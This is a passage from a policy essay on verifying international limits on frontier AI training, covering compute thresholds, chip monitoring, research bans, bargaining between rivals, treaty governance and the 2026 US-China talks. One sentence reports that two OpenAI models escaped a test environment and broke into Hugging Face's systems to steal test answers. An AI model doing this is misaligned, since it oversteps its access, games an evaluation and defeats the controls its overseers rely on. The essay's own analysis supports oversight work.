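| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Bans computing faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit, but monitors clusters above 16 H100s |
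| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) |

The draft treaty sets the lowest limits because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Its ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in 2025, to allow for better algorithms that need less compute. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights, so governments can limit how much people improve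 them but cannot stop people from using them.

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would have left existing models legal, since the largest runs of 2025 were on the order of 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's figures. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, the two proposals with this limit, rely on licences for runs below it and on a cluster speed limit to slow down a breakout. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster running at the speed limit would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP under *A Narrow Path* and 290 days under *Keep the Future Human*.

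The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest bans may amount to only a few years of progress in training efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take three years.

### Lower limits and fewer loose chips

An agreement could lower its limits on a schedule. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban would have to drop from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 within about four years to keep up. The ban would then forbid training that 16 chips can do in a week. Negotiators would also have to guess the rate of progress, which nobody knows, and progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of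 ordinary progress.

The draft treaty lets its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The body would also test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to measure how capable such models have become. Adjusting the limits based on these measurements is more sensible than following a fixed timetable, although the tests would not cover methods discovered in secret.

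Gathering chips into monitored sites would leave fewer for a cheater to use. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100s into a declared facility. Owners would retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely. They would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Barnett suggests that governments start now by steering small buyers towards renting computing power, which keeps the chips in large data centers.

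He also mentions a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would be effective against DiLoCo because each site has to hold a copy of the model. But other methods split the model between sites. The company Pluralis Research has used one to train models with about 8 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models.

The draft treaty would also allow a cap on the annual production of AI chips, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. But if the compute needed for dangerous AI falls threefold a year, even an unchanged stock of chips becomes three times as useful each year. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would lengthen the time a breakout takes to perhaps a decade. The drafters rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe inspectors can monitor the chips.

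### Restricting research

None of these measures slows the algorithmic progress that makes them necessary, so the draft treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms rivals could use to check such bans.

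Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods using less than 8 H100-equivalents. The smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor has 16. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster in the world as small as 8.

It helps inspectors that many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which are worth using. It also helps that relatively few people, probably tens of thousands, can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce their total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at a tenth of the effort the compute needed would fall by about 10 percent a year, taking ten years to fall threefold instead of one.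 A criminal ban would affect a secret state programme least.

Scher would rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to find covert projects. He would offer informants and their families asylum, along with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would need proof that it had been given the right code and that nobody had deceived it.

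The most useful check uses compute monitoring to detect forbidden research. A team that discovers a better method on a hidden cluster may want to use it in a large training run. If inspectors review the code for every large run on monitored chips, an unfamiliar method is evidence of forbidden research. They can also test new models for abilities that the declared compute, data and algorithms don't explain. Monitoring several ingredients makes it harder for a cheater to replace one with another. Inspectors would still miss a team that both discovers the method and uses it at a secret site, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

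AI systems that can do the research themselves would make such a site more dangerous. It would need chips but hardly any people, so there might be nobody to inform on it. But at declared sites, inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research much more closely than human researchers without violating anyone's privacy. Scher warns that governments could misuse powers to monitor people by repressing opponents or legitimate science.

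### How long compute remains a useful signal

People who trust compute as a signal of dangerous AI often have a different goal from people who think it will soon stop being reliable. The first group wants to warn governments when someone is training a model beyond today's best, while the second wants to keep a known dangerous capability out of everyone's hands for good.

There is a strong case for monitoring compute as a warning signal. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year even as algorithms improved, because developers use the savings to build better models. Daley considers training compute a defensible signal for the near future. Evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale also supports this view. A rival that wants to overtake the leaders will probably still need a very large cluster, or several linked ones.

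The case is much weaker for permanent denial, because every improvement lets smaller groups reach the same capability. Barnett judges that algorithmic progress and the creation and release of dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse, but thinks governments could recover from a refusal to admit inspectors or a failure of monitoring equipment. He also argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

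Barnett works for MIRI, and his conclusion depends partly on the institute's high estimates of the danger. But some of his recommendations, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing monitoring equipment, make sense even if progress is slow. Governments could relax these measures later if they proved unnecessary, but they could not recall a published algorithm or a copied model.

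## The bargain between rivals and the body that runs it

Monitoring can show each government that the other is keeping to a limit, but it cannot make either of them want one. They first have to find a shared interest that the limit would serve. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that arms control rests on interests that enemies share, such as avoiding a war that neither wants. They counted as arms control any military cooperation that served such an interest, including informal restraint without a treaty or inspectors.

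*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements. Besides verification, it discusses incentives to join, the balance of power between members, and enforcement.

### When the leader and the follower would accept monitoring

A government will compare what it expects from an agreement with what it expects from racing. In an invented example, the winner of a race gets 5, the loser gets 1, both get 0 if there is a catastrophe, and an agreement gives the two sides 6 to divide. If both believe that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing without a catastrophe is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 to the leader and 1.8 to the follower.

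A 10 percent risk of catastrophe lowers these values to about 3.8 and 1.6. Both sides then gain from an agreement that gives the leader 4 and the follower 2, for instance by allowing the leader more chips. But the leader would refuse an equal split, worth 3 to each, unless it believed the risk was above 29 percent.

Agreement becomes harder if both sides are optimistic. If the follower believes its own chance of winning is 60 percent, while the leader still believes it has an 80 percent chance, their expected payoffs from a race without a catastrophe add up to 7.6. Under an agreement they have only 6 to divide, so no split satisfies both until they put the risk of catastrophe above 21 percent.

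Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage raises these thresholds. If the winner takes all 6 and the loser gets nothing, the two optimists need to see a risk above 29 percent, and the leader refuses an equal split until the risk passes about 38 percent. The belief also makes cheating harder to deter and gives the follower little reason to trust a leader that expects never to need its cooperation again.

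Public statements in 2026 suggest that both governments still want to win the AI race. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them.

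A leader is more likely to accept monitoring if its lead is short or shrinking. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Talks may also help the leader learn about its rival. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

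A limit on both sides could help the follower by stopping the leader from pulling further ahead. But inspections would show the leader exactly how far behind the follower is, and a limit might make the gap permanent. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or an equal say in running the agreement.

### Rivalry and shared danger

Sceptics think an AI agreement is unrealistic while the US and China are still racing each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition, mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Each country sees the other as the problem, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). The treaty's drafters acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development.

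Rivals have reached agreements in worse conditions, however. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Within ten months they had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals and signed the partial test ban. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI pact could also work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would help in an assurance dilemma, where both governments want restraint but doubt each other, but it would help less if either government still preferred to race.

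The Cuban comparison is also limited because leaders in 1962 knew what nuclear weapons did to cities, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. The drafters cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early, but they note that it prohibits only the use and transfer of such weapons, not their testing. Blinding lasers also offered no prospect of lasting dominance.

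The drafters expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough. In the invented example, a 10 percent risk is enough for an agreement that favours the leader but not for an equal one. The draft treaty gives the United States and China equal vetoes, and its drafters admit that it gives up the American lead. To sign it, the United States would therefore have to value its lead less than the example assumes, or fear a catastrophe more.

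### Who would govern the draft treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the draft treaty, which is unusually detailed about institutions, in November 2025. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how owners use them, and control restricted research. The council would appoint the technical body's head for four years, renewable once, and each council member could veto the body's decisions.

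Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only council members would vote. Council members would also fund the regular budget. The drafters expect the council might later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

Several countries already have such leverage. The treaty would work only if the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan helped control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, so any of them could demand a seat in return.

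Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Entry declarations and the benefits of joining

Each member would also have to register its clusters within the 120 days allowed for moving chips into declared facilities. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The member's government would then update the register at least every 90 days.

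The first register would probably be incomplete. According to an appendix to the draft treaty, governments are expected to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters, with 16 chips, are expected to take until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline. A cluster that officials overlooked would look the same to inspectors as one they hid, so the parties might allow corrections without penalty for a limited time. The drafters also want governments to collect intelligence on each other's clusters before the treaty takes effect, so that they can check the declarations against it.

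Membership would bring access to chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus even between members, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

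Countries outside the treaty could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centers, unless members cut off that access too. The drafters estimated in 2025 that an agreement between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps two years before the next most advanced country caught up. The two governments could therefore start alone, but would eventually need nearly all countries to join or accept the limits.

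### Inspections and doubtful evidence

Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and give written approval before anyone began a training run above 10^22 FLOP. Either side could refuse, so a Chinese inspector could block a fairly small training run in California, and an American inspector could block one in Shanghai.

Both powers would see everything the technical body learned, and each would also run its own verification with help from its intelligence agencies. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, could rely more on automatic equipment and admit foreign inspectors less often. The drafters acknowledge that other members might consider this unfair.

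A government that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If doubts remained, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the accused government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

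This procedure could take more than six days, twice as long as 10,000 hidden H100s would need to exceed the treaty's training limit. Inspectors might still arrive before a larger run finished if somebody noticed the site early and the council decided quickly.

The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. The council orders inspections and determines violations by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The inspected party would also have to approve the members of the inspection team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Negotiators could adopt a similar default, with inspections going ahead unless both powers objected. The yearly limit would then prevent either side from harassing the other with constant requests.

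### Responding to a violation

If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, order the government to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. For the most dangerous cases, the draft treaty would also permit "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first.

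Any member could take a protective action on its own if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the operation to change a government or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States and China could again veto any finding against themselves.

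The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents. But inspectors lost access after those air strikes. A strike on a known data center might likewise destroy it but leave inspectors knowing less about the others.

A strike on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, and few people would rely on a promise not to retaliate. A more credible threat, used in Gan's model, is that the honest side will resume its own development. Carrying out this threat would end the agreement, so negotiators would also need smaller responses. For example, a government that refused an inspection might have to switch off a declared cluster until inspectors gained access. If it refused that too, the other side could restart a matching part of its own work.

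### Withdrawal

A member could leave the draft treaty after giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, the departing state would have to disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over to the council's control. The drafters say this goes beyond any precedent they could readily find.

A state that left the agreement to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not stop its programme. The requirement to disable clusters would still be useful as a warning, because a state's refusal would make its intentions clear to other members.

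The drafters mention several ways to make withdrawal harder. Members could use off switches and licences like those discussed earlier, or place important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. All of these would give others power over a country's economy even while it obeyed the rules, so a country might reasonably prefer an agreement that is easier to leave.

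### A standing agency or a two-party commission

Arms control offers two models for running an agreement. Under the INF and START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other and judged the results themselves, settling questions in joint commissions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA employs its own inspectors, who report to a board of member states.

| | Standing agency | Two-party commission |
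|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors** | The agency's own staff, from many countries | Officials of the rival government |
| **Judgement** | A board, which can vote | The two governments, either of which can block a finding |
| **Secrets** | More people might leak them, but they need not go to the rival | The rival learns them directly |
| **Other countries** | They can join and receive the findings | They have to rely on what the two governments tell them |
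| **Time to set up** | Probably years | Possibly months |

A standing agency becomes more useful as the number of sites and countries grows. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Two governments would struggle to manage worldwide monitoring like this through occasional meetings. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to rely on a new agency's judgement for its survival, and both would keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance.

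IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a simpler two-party body. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two sides would review incidents together. The proposal adapts an existing forum in which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. The body would handle accidents and misunderstandings but not police limits on AI development.

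The draft treaty combines the two models. Its technical body resembles the IAEA, but political control stays with the two powers. It might make sense to begin with a commission and add an agency once the first limits apply to other countries. That way, the commission could settle the first disputes without waiting for dozens of governments to negotiate a charter.

### What had been agreed by December 2026

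None of the AI commitments that the United States and China announced in 2026 includes verification. Verification receives more attention in two documents from outside government: a statement by AI company employees and a paper by Chinese and Western researchers.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, especially for AI systems that design their own successors. They did not ask any company to slow down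 yet.

OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan's article mentions verification only when summarising outside experts, who said the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown. Amodo likewise treats the tools the signatories requested as verification technology. The statement is best read as a request for verification research, since it commits nobody to inspections.

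The government talks grew out of a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After the leaders met again in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The September meeting otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

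*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which were nearly identical except that the Chinese text used "AI" where the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. The difference hardly matters for an incident channel, but a treaty that banned "superintelligence" would need a definition that both governments accepted.

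Lonergan points out that the dialogue and channel have no verification or enforcement mechanism and do not limit either side's AI. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, the governments still had not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

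Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's report mentions no way to check this. Counting chips would not help, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may run on the same hardware as one that does not. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

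The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and 10 colleagues, 2026) on 24 November. The paper examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

Judging by these names, inspections and audits would belong to the first approach and cryptographic proofs to the second. The third would probably include security features in chips and monitoring equipment in data centers. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing and more discussion with governments and industry. Their paper doesn't bind either government, but negotiators would need a list like this of claims that both sides consider worth checking. It helps that Chinese and Western experts worked on it together.

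### From notification to limits

Governments could build towards verified limits in steps, each useful even if the next one failed. An appendix to the draft treaty sets out one path, which its drafters describe as hypothetical and do not specifically recommend. The sequence below draws on that path and on the proposals above.

| Step | What the two governments would do | Verification involved |
|---|---|---|
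| 1. Notification | Warn each other about serious incidents, then announce very large training runs in advance | None at first |
| 2. Shared test methods | Compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities | None |
| 3. Joint tests | Install monitoring equipment on agreed servers and try to defeat it | Trials only |
| 4. Declarations | Exchange chip inventories and check a sample | Of location and number |
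| 5. Limits | Cap training runs and inspect how owners use their chips | Full |

The September channel begins the first step, but the governments still have to define an incident. A useful definition would name specific events, such as a model escaping its developer's control or breaking into another country's systems. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The drafters would add a confidential annual exchange about the purpose, abilities and hardware of each country's most consequential AI systems, but not their weights or algorithms.

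The second step may also have begun. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Officials could discuss the sensitive parts, and researchers could cover the rest in unofficial talks. Each side would have to be careful about what it shares, because the other might learn how to achieve a dangerous ability from a detailed test for it.

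Joint tests would give the two sides their first evidence of whether verification works between them. Like the Soviet and American scientists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, engineers could work on real equipment before their governments agreed on any limit. They could use servers that hold no secrets, so a failure would do little harm. Negotiators would learn from the results which promises they could check, and therefore which limits were worth proposing.

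Declarations would carry more risk, since the other side could use a list of data centers to choose targets. Each government could begin by declaring its large commercial sites, which the other side's satellites have probably found already. Limits would come last because they require all the earlier steps and a solution to the consensus problem in the draft treaty.

Caution at every step would take time that the parties may not have. If the first four steps took a year each, and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, that capability would need only 1/81 as much compute by the time any limit took effect. Some of the work should run in parallel. Engineers can test equipment while diplomats are still defining what counts as an incident, and each government can start tracking its own chips without waiting for the other. The Center for American Progress makes a related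 argument for using the talks to gain time, which it considers the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control.
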